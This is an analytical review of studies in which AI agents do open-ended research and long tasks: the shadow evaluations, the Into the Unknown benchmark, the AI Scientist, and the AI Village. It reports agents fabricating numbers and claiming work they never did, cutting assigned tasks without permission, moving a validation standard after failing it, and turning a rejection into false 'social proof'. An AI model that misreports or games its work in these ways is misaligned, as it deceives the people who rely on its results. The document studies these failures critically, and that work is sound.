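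This time the agent spent all its money, but in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the run trying out a series of hypotheses and began a larger test of one only when most of the budget was gone. That left a few hundred dollars for writing, enough for a couple of drafts. Both the Opus agents and Sol failed to divide their budgets well between exploring and following through. The Opus agents settled too early and left money unspent that they could have used, while Sol explored for so long that it couldn't afford a proper test of what it found.

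The result was again a negative finding with no new contribution, and the draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices. The AI reviewers rejected it. Sol was much better at finding and using a data set with a real change in it, whereas the Opus agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. It also registered its hypotheses and didn't invent a positive result. Kirgis and colleagues report no grade from the original authors for this run, so the claim that it failed in the same way rests on the team's own reading.

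### What the coauthors expected

Before the runs, twelve of the study's collaborators answered a survey about what they expected to happen. They knew the details of the scaffold but not the research questions. One didn't answer an open-ended question about failure modes, so some of the counts are out of eleven.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A paper earns at least a weak accept | Median chance of 30% | No |
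| The agent takes shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't | 10 of 12 expected it | Yes |
| The agent gets stuck in a loop of errors it can't fix | 9 of 11 expected it | No |
| The agent reports its results selectively | 7 of 11 expected it | No evidence in the logs |
| A paper has obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 expected it | Yes, both were too long |
| The agent makes up results | 6 of 11 expected it | Five cases among subagents, all caught |

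The forecasters were too pessimistic about the engineering but roughly right about the research. Seven of the twelve predicted that a failure would come from a lack of creativity and judgment, and only one expected it to come from execution. Their estimates of the chance of a weak accept varied widely, from 10% or less to 95%.

They also gave a median chance of 60% that an agent would meet a more moderate standard. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) concludes that both medians held up, but this is doubtful for the 60%. The survey described the moderate standard as answering the question in a novel and defensible way, or impressing the reviewer, without producing an acceptable paper. Kirgis and colleagues use a looser standard, counting the agents' minor findings and good literature reviews. In any case, one study can't show that a forecast of 30% or 60% was well judged.

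### Objections and replies

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. If agents could write an acceptable paper 30% of the time, two attempts would both fail about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The logs are better evidence than the grades, because similar failures appeared in all five runs, counting two pilots and the Codex repeat. But those runs covered only two research questions, TabPFN (three runs) and Personas (two runs). Kirgis and colleagues accept that agents might do better on incremental research that needs less creativity.

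The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa commented that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, though he said he would leave this out of a real review. The graders are also coauthors of the study, and one member of its core team helped write the original TabPFN paper. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers are clearly poor and that other experts can judge the materials. For now, outsiders can do this only for the Personas paper, because the team is withholding the agent's TabPFN paper and its logs until the original is public. Bias could plausibly have lowered a paper's score by a point, but it can't explain why both papers broke the page limit or why one claimed something was impossible after a few failed attempts.

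Many people suspect the scaffold caused the failures. Of the twelve forecasters, three thought a stronger scaffold could have prevented a failure, eight said maybe and one said no. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the TabPFN run had nearly three times as many restarts as the Personas run and failed in much the same way. They also had Claude Fable 5 try to improve the scaffold after the pilots. It made sweeping changes, some based on a single example, and none seemed to address the main problems. The Codex repeat is the best evidence against this suspicion, although it changed both the model and the scaffold, and the team spent less time adapting Codex.

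A reader of AI as Normal Technology objected that budgeting, keeping track of goals and deciding when work is good enough may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. Some of the same researchers worked on *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues), which notes that it has become harder to trace changes in an agent's performance to its separate components. *rTaste* (2026), a test of early-stage research judgment, helps with this by running each of six models both as a single researcher and as a team, with the same limits and the same literature search tool. The shadow evaluations can't separate the model from the scaffold in this way, so they are evidence about particular combinations of the two.

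More time would probably have produced longer papers with the same faults, as Kirgis and colleagues expect, unless something also made the agents start again. The agents had six days, much less than the original authors had, but they were answering only one question from each paper. The original authors had also helped to set the computing budget, and the Opus agents didn't use all of it.

The instructions required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure. Kirgis and colleagues admit that this may have pushed the TabPFN agent into writing up a negative result, but they argue that a human researcher might have backtracked much earlier. They are right about the timing, because the agent had given up on all six approaches days before the deadline. The objection to the instructions is stronger at the end of the run, when the most accurate answer may have been that six ideas had failed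 and the question was still open. A grader using a NeurIPS form would have rejected that answer too.

The coauthors disagree about the underlying fault. Some see a lack of creativity, others see poor reasoning or judgment, and a third group suspects epistemic lock-in, in which an agent forms an early view and can't abandon it. These faults would need quite different remedies. If the problem is lock-in, a subagent that knows nothing of the earlier attempts might solve it with today's models. If the agent has run out of ideas, the subagent would probably suggest the same six approaches. If the agent's judgment is poor, the subagent might come up with a good idea and then reject it after another tiny test.

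None of the runs forced a restart, so they can't settle this. The good first hypotheses are evidence against a general lack of ideas. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an experiment by Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they had learned, but none of them improved. That suggests they have trouble learning from failure, which would fit lock-in or poor judgment better than a shortage of ideas.

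The team's views could also have affected the study. Some of its core members are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, will soon lead to runaway progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have since announced STABL, a research organization based partly on the view that slow human and organizational change will limit AI's effects more than the technology's capabilities will (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). The team disclosed its position in the paper, recruited coauthors who don't all share it, and wants people who disagree to join the core team for later studies.

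Even if the results hold up, AI progress may not depend much on open-ended research, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much it does. AI as Normal Technology applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to this question. If agents do a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole gets faster by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Making half the work a hundred times faster would not quite double the overall pace. If nearly all the work is raising scores, the speedup could be very large, and the agents' trouble with open questions would matter much less.

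The models in these runs are no longer the newest. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to run more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Narayanan, one of the study's leaders, doubts that raising scores at scale can lead to recursive self-improvement, but MINT Research reports that he is "very open" to the possibility that the limits on judgment and creativity will shift quickly.

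## Follow-up studies and papers written by agents

Two rejected papers can show how an agent's plans go wrong, but not how often this happens or which models avoid it. *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark from October 2026, gave nine agents 15 research problems each, which produced 135 papers to grade. A scientist had chosen the direction of each paper. In two other projects, agents also chose their own topics.

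### Follow-ups to real papers

Ten scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, supplied the problems. Each proposed follow-ups to their own work that, as far as they knew, nobody had published and that would deserve publication if done well. The fields include quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry and materials science. An agent can do all the experiments on a computer. Some problems require a better method, such as one that reconstructs an unknown function from fewer measurements. About half are exploratory. In one, the agent must find how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate, so it first has to work out which experiment would answer the question.

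The agent gets the original paper with its code and data, and a written specification. The specification covers the research direction, the parts of the original set-up that must stay the same, the parts the agent may design, the success conditions and the files the agent must hand in. The agent returns a paper, its code and its logs. It can use the web, and it has eight powerful GPUs for the six problems that need them.

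The researchers set no time limit. In early tests, agents often stopped before completing a submission, so the scaffold restarts an agent up to five times and has it review its work each time, a technique programmers call a Ralph Wiggum loop. The restarts end early if the agent judges its submission complete.

Each problem has its own checklist, and the items fall under three conditions. Integrity means the work contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims, so every number in the paper must match a log. Completeness means the agent handed in everything the specification required. Sufficiency means the work meets the standard the scientist set. The agents could read all these requirements before they started. GPT-6 Astra graded every item four times, and an item passed if at least three verdicts were favorable.

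### No valid paper in 135 attempts

None of the 135 submissions met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers met each condition under strict grading, which requires every item to pass, and under looser grading, which requires 90% of items to pass.

| Agent | Integrity, strict | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, strict | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, strict | Sufficiency, 90% |
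|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Models differ widely. Claude Opus 5 passed 60% of the integrity items and its successor, Opus 5.5, passed 90%, so this weakness doesn't look like a permanent feature of language models.

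The researchers call the 114 failed submissions "not honest", which is too harsh for some of them. A submission gets this label for failing a single item, and the most common fault, a mismatch between the paper and its code, can come from carelessness. But 85 submissions reported numbers that contradicted the agent's own records, and 68 claimed work the agent had never done.

Claude Opus 4.8 made false claims of this kind in nine of its 15 papers. Surprisingly, the same model showed no sign of misrepresenting its experiments in the shadow evaluations. The long specifications may explain part of the difference, since an agent with dozens of required tasks has many more chances to falsely report one as done.

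Most submissions (128) also had missing or inadequate versions of required files or records, such as a plan timestamped before the tests or a separate log for each training run. A missing log doesn't make a result wrong, and the judge found that only 83 papers missed scientific targets. But it also found that 120 broke the rules for the method or experiments and 104 had inadequate analysis.

### How agents left work undone

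The researchers read the records of 64 runs. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently, treating a narrow check as proof that everything was done. In 34, it noticed an unmet requirement but described the shortfall in the paper instead of going back to fix it. In 21, it reduced the task without permission by running fewer experiments or making an easier comparison. Some runs had two or all three faults.

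Claude Fable 5 made the first kind of mistake in a run about kernels, a type of mathematical function. It planned to test four families of kernels at two settings, 6 and 7, but its script for launching the experiments included these families only at setting 7, leaving out four planned experiments. The agent then wrote a second script to check that every experiment had finished, but it took the list of experiments from the launch script instead of the original plan. The second script therefore reported "41/41", when the right answer was 41 of 45.

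Later reviews didn't help because the agent kept trusting the checker. Confirming that every planned experiment had run was a sensible subgoal, and the agent would have achieved it if it had compared the results with the plan itself rather than a faulty copy.

GPT-5.6 Sol did not backtrack enough while developing a method to predict the energies of metals. Its method beat the older one when trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest, but did worse when fitted to the whole data set. After many attempts to improve it, the agent acknowledged that the method also missed the target for learning from less data and did worse on all three additional metals. It then wrote the paper around these results without trying a different approach.

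In a plasma physics run, Claude Opus 4.8 changed its validation standard after failing to meet it. It used smaller simulations than the original study and stated in advance how closely they had to match the published results. The simulations failed this test at two of the four points. The agent then argued that the test relied on a false assumption and that a different comparison, which the simulations passed at three points, was the correct one. It reported the original failure and may have been right about the physics, but the new comparison doesn't replace the validation it had committed to.

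Some of the 34 cases of insufficient backtracking look more defensible. In one, the agent found that established methods did worse than random sampling on a three-dimensional problem, which contradicted the original paper. It tested two explanations with controlled experiments, found that neither could account for the gap, and reported that the cause was unknown. The auditors counted this as a fault because the specification required it to reproduce the earlier pattern. Many careful scientists would have done much the same thing, at least if they had a deadline. (This agent didn't.)

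The audit probably leaves out the two newest models, Astra and Opus 5.5. The researchers drew the 64 runs from a pool of 105 submissions, which is the number seven agents would produce with 15 problems each. They say the sample covers all nine agents, but their analysis of the same pool describes GPT-5.6 Sol as the only agent with any paper that passed the integrity check. That can't be true if the pool included Astra and Opus 5.5. The counts of 58, 34 and 21 are therefore better evidence about the models of midsummer 2026 than about the current leaders.

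### Longer runs did no better

An average run took about 14 hours, but the slowest agents were among the worst. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran for a median of 19.5 hours and passed far fewer of the items than GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran for a median of 2.9 hours.

The researchers measured the relationship between run length and pass rate with Somers' D, a statistic that compares pairs of runs. It is 1 if the longer run always has the higher pass rate, −1 if it always has the lower one, and about zero if length makes no difference. For different agents working on the same problem, D was −0.31 for the integrity items and −0.32 for the other requirements. That is probably mainly because the slow agents were weak. For the same agent working on different problems, D was −0.02 and −0.06, too close to zero to mean anything.

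Extra time may still help. If harder problems take longer, a comparison between problems would hide the benefit. A better test would give the same agent different amounts of time on the same problem. But even without a deadline, the agents in this study were bad at judging when to stop. They could have kept working, but chose to stop, usually with important requirements unmet.

### How much the zero shows

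The score of zero from 135 attempts makes the results look worse than they are. Astra passed 84% of the completeness and sufficiency items. If a problem had 20 such items and Astra had an independent 84% chance of passing each, it would pass all 20 only 3% of the time. There are also no human-written versions of these follow-ups to grade for comparison, and a good one might well fail because of a missing log. The 90% grading is fairer, but Astra still fell short of the scientist's standard on 11 of the 15 problems.

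An AI also wrote the first draft of the requirements. Each scientist described a direction and what would count as success, and Claude Opus 5 expanded this into a full specification and list of items. The scientists then made 112 edits. One edit cut the table of targets for a materials problem from five to three, removing a target for speed. Some of the remaining requirements may reflect the AI's thoroughness more than what the scientists would have asked for on their own.

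The AI judge agreed fairly well with the scientists, who each read three follow-ups to their own papers without knowing which agent had written which. It agreed with all 41 of their assessments of whether a paper had followed the direction successfully. It also agreed with about 80% of the major weaknesses that the scientists listed and its items covered. Agreement on overall scientific quality and impact was lower, at 64% to 69% depending on the averaging method. One scientist complained that a paper summarized earlier work without using it to motivate the new method, but the judge had rated the paper's engagement with that work as substantive.

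Almost all of this tests whether the judge can recognize faults in bad papers, so there is little evidence on whether it would recognize a good one. The judge is also Astra, the same model as the top-ranked agent, and the scientists' comparison didn't include any of Astra's papers. Astra might favor its own work, which makes its lead over Opus 5.5 less certain than the table suggests, but that bias can't explain why its own papers failed too.

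The bigger limit for judging self-direction is that the scientist chose the direction and the specifications set many of the subgoals. The materials problem, for example, prescribes tests on 5%, 10%, 15% and so on of the training data, with ten random samples at each step. The agents still had to invent methods and, on the exploratory problems, design the main experiments. But they often failed by skipping work that the specification had spelled out, so vagueness wasn't the main problem. An agent that cuts down an explicit assignment will probably be even quicker to cut down its own plan, and the agents in the shadow evaluations did cut down theirs.

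### Agents that choose the question

If an agent also chooses the research question, a bad paper may come from a bad idea, bad execution or both. The best-known system that chooses its own questions is the AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and several universities. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of it.

People give the first version a small working program, such as one that trains a language model on Shakespeare. A model then proposes batches of ideas that vary or extend earlier ones in an archive. It writes a hypothesis and a plan for each idea, and rates the idea from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then searches the literature for up to ten rounds, and the system discards ideas too close to published work.

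The second version needs no starting program. Given a topic, it searches the literature while writing proposals that resemble paper abstracts. The scaffold then takes an idea through four stages: a basic working version, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations (tests that remove or change one component at a time). Each stage builds a tree of experiments. A model writes and runs the code for several experiments at once. The system repairs some of the broken ones and extends the working ones that another model rates as most promising. At the end of each stage, a model picks the best experiment, and the next stage starts from it.

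One run tested whether slowing down part of a neural network's learning would stop it from relying on shortcuts, such as recognizing a digit by its color. The first experiment used colored digits. Later experiments fixed a crash, balanced the data and added pictures of faces and birds.

The model therefore chooses the idea and the details of each experiment, but the scaffold sets the order of work and most of the rules for moving on. The system routinely backtracks within the tree of experiments, since none runs for more than an hour. But the phases run in order, and once the experiments begin, the system doesn't go back to the archive for a different idea.

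Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, gave agents less structure. They named a field of computer science, such as computer vision or operating system design, and let the agent do the rest. Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code (K2.5) each made three attempts in each of 13 fields, producing 117 papers for about $9 each.

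This is close to level (d), where the agent gets only a general direction. The agents chose their own research questions, but people had given them short written guidelines for each phase. For finding an idea, the guidelines recommended reading the newest papers first, looking for gaps in their limitations sections, and drafting several candidates. The agent then had to search for earlier versions of its idea and write a proposal that included what would refute its hypothesis.

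The agents' choices followed strong habits. Codex wrote empirical studies 87% of the time, many of them small pilots, and often used a question as the title. Kimi Code presented 79% of its papers as new methods, usually with an invented name. Claude Code split its papers mostly between the two types. All three wrote their experiments in Python, even for operating systems, where C would be more natural. The models in the potion-making game were similarly consistent when they could choose their own goals.

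### Plans that were too big or too small

Zhang and colleagues checked every paper against its code and results. Two of them looked at each paper, along with reviews by the three agents.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments planned per attempt | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Papers with too few or too narrow experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers whose experiments departed from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |
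| Papers that contradicted their own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fabricated or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |

Kimi Code planned the most experiments but spent the least time, about four hours per paper compared with 13 for Claude Code. It often made up results or reported comparisons it had never run. Codex planned few experiments and reported them accurately, but its studies were often too small to show much. Neither had matched its subgoals to its resources. All the agents tended to compare their methods with old ones, even when the same paper cited newer ones.

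When Zhang and colleagues reran Codex on faster chips in the eight GPU-based fields, the average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. They conclude that the agent's ability to design experiments is the limiting factor, which is plausible, although they tried this with only one agent. The agents also spent almost none of their time revising their work.

Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference. They didn't submit the papers to one, but a reviewer who opened the files would probably have rejected most of them.

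The study shows much less about whether the agents chose good questions. The researchers judged integrity themselves and left novelty to the AI reviewers because novelty is more subjective. Those reviewers gave experimental rigor the lowest marks for all three agents, which suggests that the ideas weren't the worst part. But *Into the Unknown* cites a study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang in which the apparent novelty of ideas from language models largely disappeared once someone carried them out.

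### What peer review can show

The AI Scientist is the only one of these systems to have had a paper pass real peer review. Its developers gave it the theme of a workshop on ideas that hadn't worked, held at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They submitted three of the resulting papers with the organizers' permission. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI, but not which ones.

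One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, while the other two fell short. The organizers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the developers withdrew it because they had agreed beforehand to withdraw all three. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the developers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. If someone submitted three average papers to a venue that accepts 70%, at least one would get in 97% of the time.

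Nobody edited the papers, but the developers picked the most promising outputs at each stage, then selected the final three by whether the idea fitted the workshop, the code worked and the format was right. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. But choosing which ideas and results deserve more effort is the main part of research judgment, and people did some of it in this test. The experiment shows that the system could produce an acceptable workshop paper, but it can't show that the system would have picked the right one to submit.

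Lu and colleagues at least named the only venue they had tried and reported all three decisions. Other teams might report only their acceptances, which is a serious problem because acceptance depends partly on luck. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment with two committees, one accepted 17% of the papers that the other rejected. If a team submitted ten papers like these, each with an independent 17% chance, it would get at least one accepted 84% of the time. Really bad papers would have a much lower chance, but a team can also submit many more than ten.

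To interpret an accepted paper, readers need to know how many projects the agent started, who discarded the others and how many papers the team submitted. Without this information, an acceptance is evidence that an agent can sometimes write a paper that convinces a few reviewers, but it doesn't show how often the agent picks a good question or recovers from a bad one. The final paper also leaves out most of the process, so readers may not be able to tell a lucky first idea from a well-judged change of direction.

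Reviewers who read only the paper can also miss fabricated results. Zhang and colleagues used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which sees only the manuscript, to score the 117 papers and 200 human submissions to ICLR. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, between the rejected human papers at 5.34 and the accepted ones at 5.59. When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and results, the score for Claude Code's papers fell by 0.85. The manuscript-only tool judged human papers poorly too, and its reviews favored accepting 52% of those ICLR had rejected.

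The AI Scientist's developers used a similar tool to argue that their system is improving. Their Automated Reviewer gave higher scores to papers from newer models and to papers based on more experiments. Lu and colleagues report that its decisions match those of human reviewers about as well as two human committees match each other. But it too accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR 2025 had rejected, and it read only the finished manuscript. Newer models probably produce better research, as the jump from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 in *Into the Unknown* suggests. The rising scores are weaker evidence, because a newer model may also be better at making weak experiments sound convincing.

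## The AI Village, a long field experiment with groups of agents

The AI Scientist and the other paper-writing agents worked on separate projects that each ended with a paper. In the AI Village, a group of agents has worked every weekday since April 2025, sharing a chat and getting a new broad goal every one to four weeks. One goal was to reduce global poverty as much as possible, and the organizers have told the agents several times to choose their own goals. These instructions are at levels (d) and (e) of the five levels of specification, which few other studies test.

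### How the Village runs

AI Digest, a non-profit project that tracks what AI systems can do, runs the Village. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google account, and in principle can do anything a person can do on a computer. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that after every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down what it wants to remember. The agent then starts a new session with these notes, and shortens them when they get too long. The notes carry over from one goal to the next. Sometimes an agent leaves its Twitter account out of the notes and never posts there again.

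The organizers announce each goal in the chat and usually send one to four more messages a week. They also fix technical faults and sometimes step in when the agents drift far from the goal. At first, viewers could also write in the chat, where they helped, distracted and occasionally trolled the agents. The organizers closed the chat to viewers in the summer of 2025, once the agents needed less help.

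The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day. It had grown to 27 agents running for eight hours a day by the time Kozobarich, an outside observer, described it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. No person can follow that much activity, so Claude models write the timeline's summary of each goal. AI Digest warns that these summaries may contain errors.

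### Broad goals in 2025

Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that the organizers gave 16 goals to 19 models between April and December 2025. Some agents abandoned the goal they were given. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were known for working on spreadsheets instead, sometimes for weeks. In August the goal was to complete as many games as possible in a week, and AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025) reports that o3 spent the whole week scrolling through its browser history looking for a spreadsheet. The goal was clear, so o3 didn't do this because it misunderstood what the organizers wanted.

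In September the agents had to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. They decided to study how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. At one point they planned 90 conditions, which would have required over 200 participants and a laboratory. The version they carried out had 18 conditions and needed 126 responses. They recruited 39 people in 30 hours of work over two weeks.

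The survey asked participants for the last digit of their birth year, which was supposed to determine their experimental condition. But AI Digest reports that the agents never wrote the code for this and found out only when they exported the results. The experiment therefore had no conditions at all, rather than just lacking a control condition as Tekofsky describes it, and the agents had nothing to compare. Their plan contained the right subgoals, but they worked hard on finding participants without checking that the survey assigned them to conditions. They could have found the problem by filling in the survey a few times and looking at the data.

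The November goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle. The agents made a version of Connections, a word-grouping puzzle, and after 11 days they had spent most of their time on publishing bugs and login problems. They also sent more than 120 marketing emails, but they worked mostly on getting the game running rather than making it popular.

Bugs may attract agents because the error message disappears when the fault is fixed, which gives them something like an automatic score. Agents get no such clear signal when they have a slightly better idea for finding players. They also focused on a bug in October, when they tried to reduce global poverty. According to AI Digest, they built a web page that checks which benefits a person can claim, emailed more than 50 charities about it, and spent their last day on a two-space indentation error.

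That campaign also shows that an agent can fail to notice that a subgoal has failed, which leaves it no reason to change its approach. The charity Heifer International sent the agents a polite and probably automated rejection. Kozobarich found that they recorded this as "social proof" that the page was useful and made a note to mention it in future emails. By the end they were telling other organizations that Heifer was using the page to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

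### When agents choose their own goals

On December 8, 2025, the organizers told each agent to pick any new goal it liked for the week and suggested clearing out its email inbox as a side task. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) describes the results. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 made the inbox their project and built elaborate systems for tracking contacts, although the organizers had said they hoped each agent would focus on a goal of its own. Two Claude models exchanged philosophical letters with people, and DeepSeek-V3.2 built a dashboard showing what the other agents were doing.

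Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro began cataloging what they took to be faults in their computers, under names such as "Friction Coefficient". On the second day, an organizer told the agents that they had nearly always caused these problems themselves by clicking or typing the wrong thing. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that more cataloging would be a waste of time and that it had to change direction immediately. It abandoned its whole project, but only after someone else gave it a good reason to. It then spent two and a half days trying to receive one file from another agent.

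In a similar week in February 2026, about nine agents started the same task at once, writing a standard notice about safety rules for the Village's web pages. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)* (2026) also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 28 essays in one day on the problems of groups of AI agents, and said in one of them that the Village would benefit more from a summary than from another essay.

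In May some of the agents again had a free choice, and nearly all of them wrote poems and essays or made small interactive games. One agent cited this as evidence that they had independently developed the same preference. But the agents shared a chat room and could see each other's first ideas, so their similar choices are weak evidence of independence.

Many of the projects the agents chose were about the Village itself, including dashboards, handbooks and archives. In another week of May, when the goal was to perform novel research, the agents studied whether AI judges prefer their own work and how collaboration between agents breaks down, according to AI Digest's *Perform novel research!* (2026). These subjects are convenient because the agents already have the data. Projects with an outside audience are slower because the agents now need the organizers' approval before contacting people.

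An archive is a legitimate choice for an agent free to choose its own goals, though a person would usually want to know who would use it. Kozobarich found that the agents wrote guides for newcomers without directing newcomers to them, and collected lessons that they later had to learn again.

### What improved during 2025

Tekofsky reports that agents in early 2025 often got stuck, got distracted or made things up within minutes or hours. Agents in late 2025 stayed on task longer. Unlike o3, GPT-5.2 hadn't abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets or invented resources such as a phone or a budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro had spent two weeks convinced it was trapped when it was actually misclicking, while Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks.

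Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly twice the pace of Claude Sonnet 3.7. Opus played 15 matches in a chess tournament and made 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Sonnet completed eight of each. These figures are evidence of better execution but little evidence of better planning, because an agent that has to play chess matches or make exhibits can start another one as soon as it finishes the last.

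Tekofsky also remarks that the newer agents often become less effective once they have done the most obvious tasks. This is an impression rather than a measurement, although the organizers had watched the agents for nine months by then. Carlini's compiler agents could use tests to find their next problem, but the Village agents have no equivalent source of tasks once the obvious ones run out.

Agents that stayed on task also didn't always pursue its purpose. In the chess tournament, the only checkmates came from agents that used the chess program Stockfish instead of choosing their own moves. Gemini 3 Pro emptied its inbox by archiving every email at once.

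### The charity goal, repeated

The Village's first goal, in April 2025, was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible for it. Four agents raised about $2,000. The organizers repeated the goal in 2026 with much more capable models and a similar number of hours, and the agents raised $510.

Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, thinks the agents raised less in 2026 mainly because fewer people were excited to follow along. Viewers had provided most of the donations in 2025. They could also write in the chat then, and they used it to encourage the agents and help them when they got stuck. A fundraiser run by AI was a novelty in 2025, but by 2026 many people were using agents at work. The newer agents did more impressive work, including several websites, a quiz and a promotional video.

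The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, on message boards for agents. They had just spent a week on a goal that involved talking to agents outside the Village, and they kept doing so. Claude Opus 4.6 or another Opus model (Tekofsky says only "Opus") wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on one small blogging site for agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that the agents were just talking to each other in circles and made a note to avoid those discussions. When it later shortened its notes, it turned this sensible decision into a warning that the discussions could cause a "context collapse within the simulation".

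Kozobarich adds that the agents worried about whether people would trust a campaign run by AI. They put more effort into ways for donors to check the campaign than into reaching donors. This was partly reasonable, because they could produce such checks but weren't allowed to contact strangers without permission.

Tekofsky refuses to conclude that the older models were better at fundraising, and compares the Village to anthropology in a real village rather than a laboratory experiment. The first fundraiser also changed what people expected of the second, so it can't be repeated. This caution seems right, because the models, the chat rules, the public mood and the preceding goal all changed at the same time, and the drop from $2,000 to $510 can't be traced to any one of them. But the lack of novelty doesn't explain why the agents advertised to other agents, which have almost no money to give.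 That was a poor choice, even though the rules on contacting people made a better one harder.

### Choosing and training a leader

In January 2026 the organizers let the agents elect a leader who would choose the week's goal. Three candidates tied with nine votes each, and DeepSeek-V3.2 won the runoff. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!* reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 chose an interactive fiction game as the goal. The agents then spent three days on four rounds of repairs. The first round restored a missing scene but added dead ends, and the second fixed the dead ends but broke the endings.

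A project in May left more to the agents. Four of them had to create their own leader by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on examples of the behavior they wanted. They had to decide what a good leader was, pick a model, write the examples and test the result. According to AI Digest's *Finetune your leader!* (2026), the organizers encouraged them to take their time and not to settle for a leader they weren't happy with.

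The agents quickly settled on a plan for fine-tuning their leader. GPT-5.5 described the leader as a manager who would hand out tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 proposed a model with about eight billion parameters, which would be fast to train. They began with 35 training examples, though developers usually need hundreds or thousands. AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* reports that their tenth attempt could send a message to the chat but couldn't use any other tool. On the third day, the organizers told the agents to use the most capable model available to them, Kimi K2.6. The agents trained the final leader on 22 different examples.

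The agents were good at finding faults once they had the better model. The new leader model kept writing placeholders instead of the goal's name, and the agents had blamed their training data. Claude Opus 4.8, which had joined them that day, found that nobody had told the model what its current goal was. Adding one line to its instructions raised its test score from 0.793 to 0.927. But the agents had earlier spent two days diagnosing the small model's failures and didn't replace it until the organizers intervened. Much as in the shadow evaluations, the agents backtracked many times on individual steps, but people made the change to the overall project.

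The leader's first big project was another dashboard of Village activity. AI Digest's *Follow your leader!* (2026) reports that the leader assigned the work and the agents built the dashboard in a week, with all 392 tests passing. But they didn't exclude people from the statistics, so the dashboard listed one of the organizers as a highly competitive AI model. Gemini 3.5 Flash often finished a task and then searched the chat history for new orders instead of finding something useful to do. That is understandable, because the organizers had told the agents to follow the leader's instructions. The agents could have voted to replace the leader at any time, but they praised it to the end.

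AI Village contrasts this lack of ambition with the 90 experimental conditions of the year before. When the organizers asked fresh copies of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash what makes a good leader, both argued against micromanagement, which is roughly what the trained leader did. The agents' long history in the Village might have changed their preferences, but the fresh copies only had to describe a good leader, so their answers may not show how they would lead. AI Village says a single run can't settle the question.

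### Four months with one goal each

On July 6, 2026, each of 22 agents received its own goal and was told to maximize it. They worked on these goals until November 6, for 742 hours, far longer than on any earlier goal. Some agents mainly produced output in large quantities. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026) reports that by the end, Gemini 3.8 Flash had recorded more than 54,000 "jobs", GLM-5.2 had listed 81,364 "patterns" of AI wellbeing, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had made 122,729 web pages about animal welfare.

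The 120,000th page probably did little to help animals. The organizers had told the agents to maximize and to be "relentless", and for part of the summer an automatic reminder went off whenever an agent seemed idle, so the totals can't show that agents are unable to stop when left alone. They do suggest that an agent with a vague aim and lots of time will often choose something it can count.

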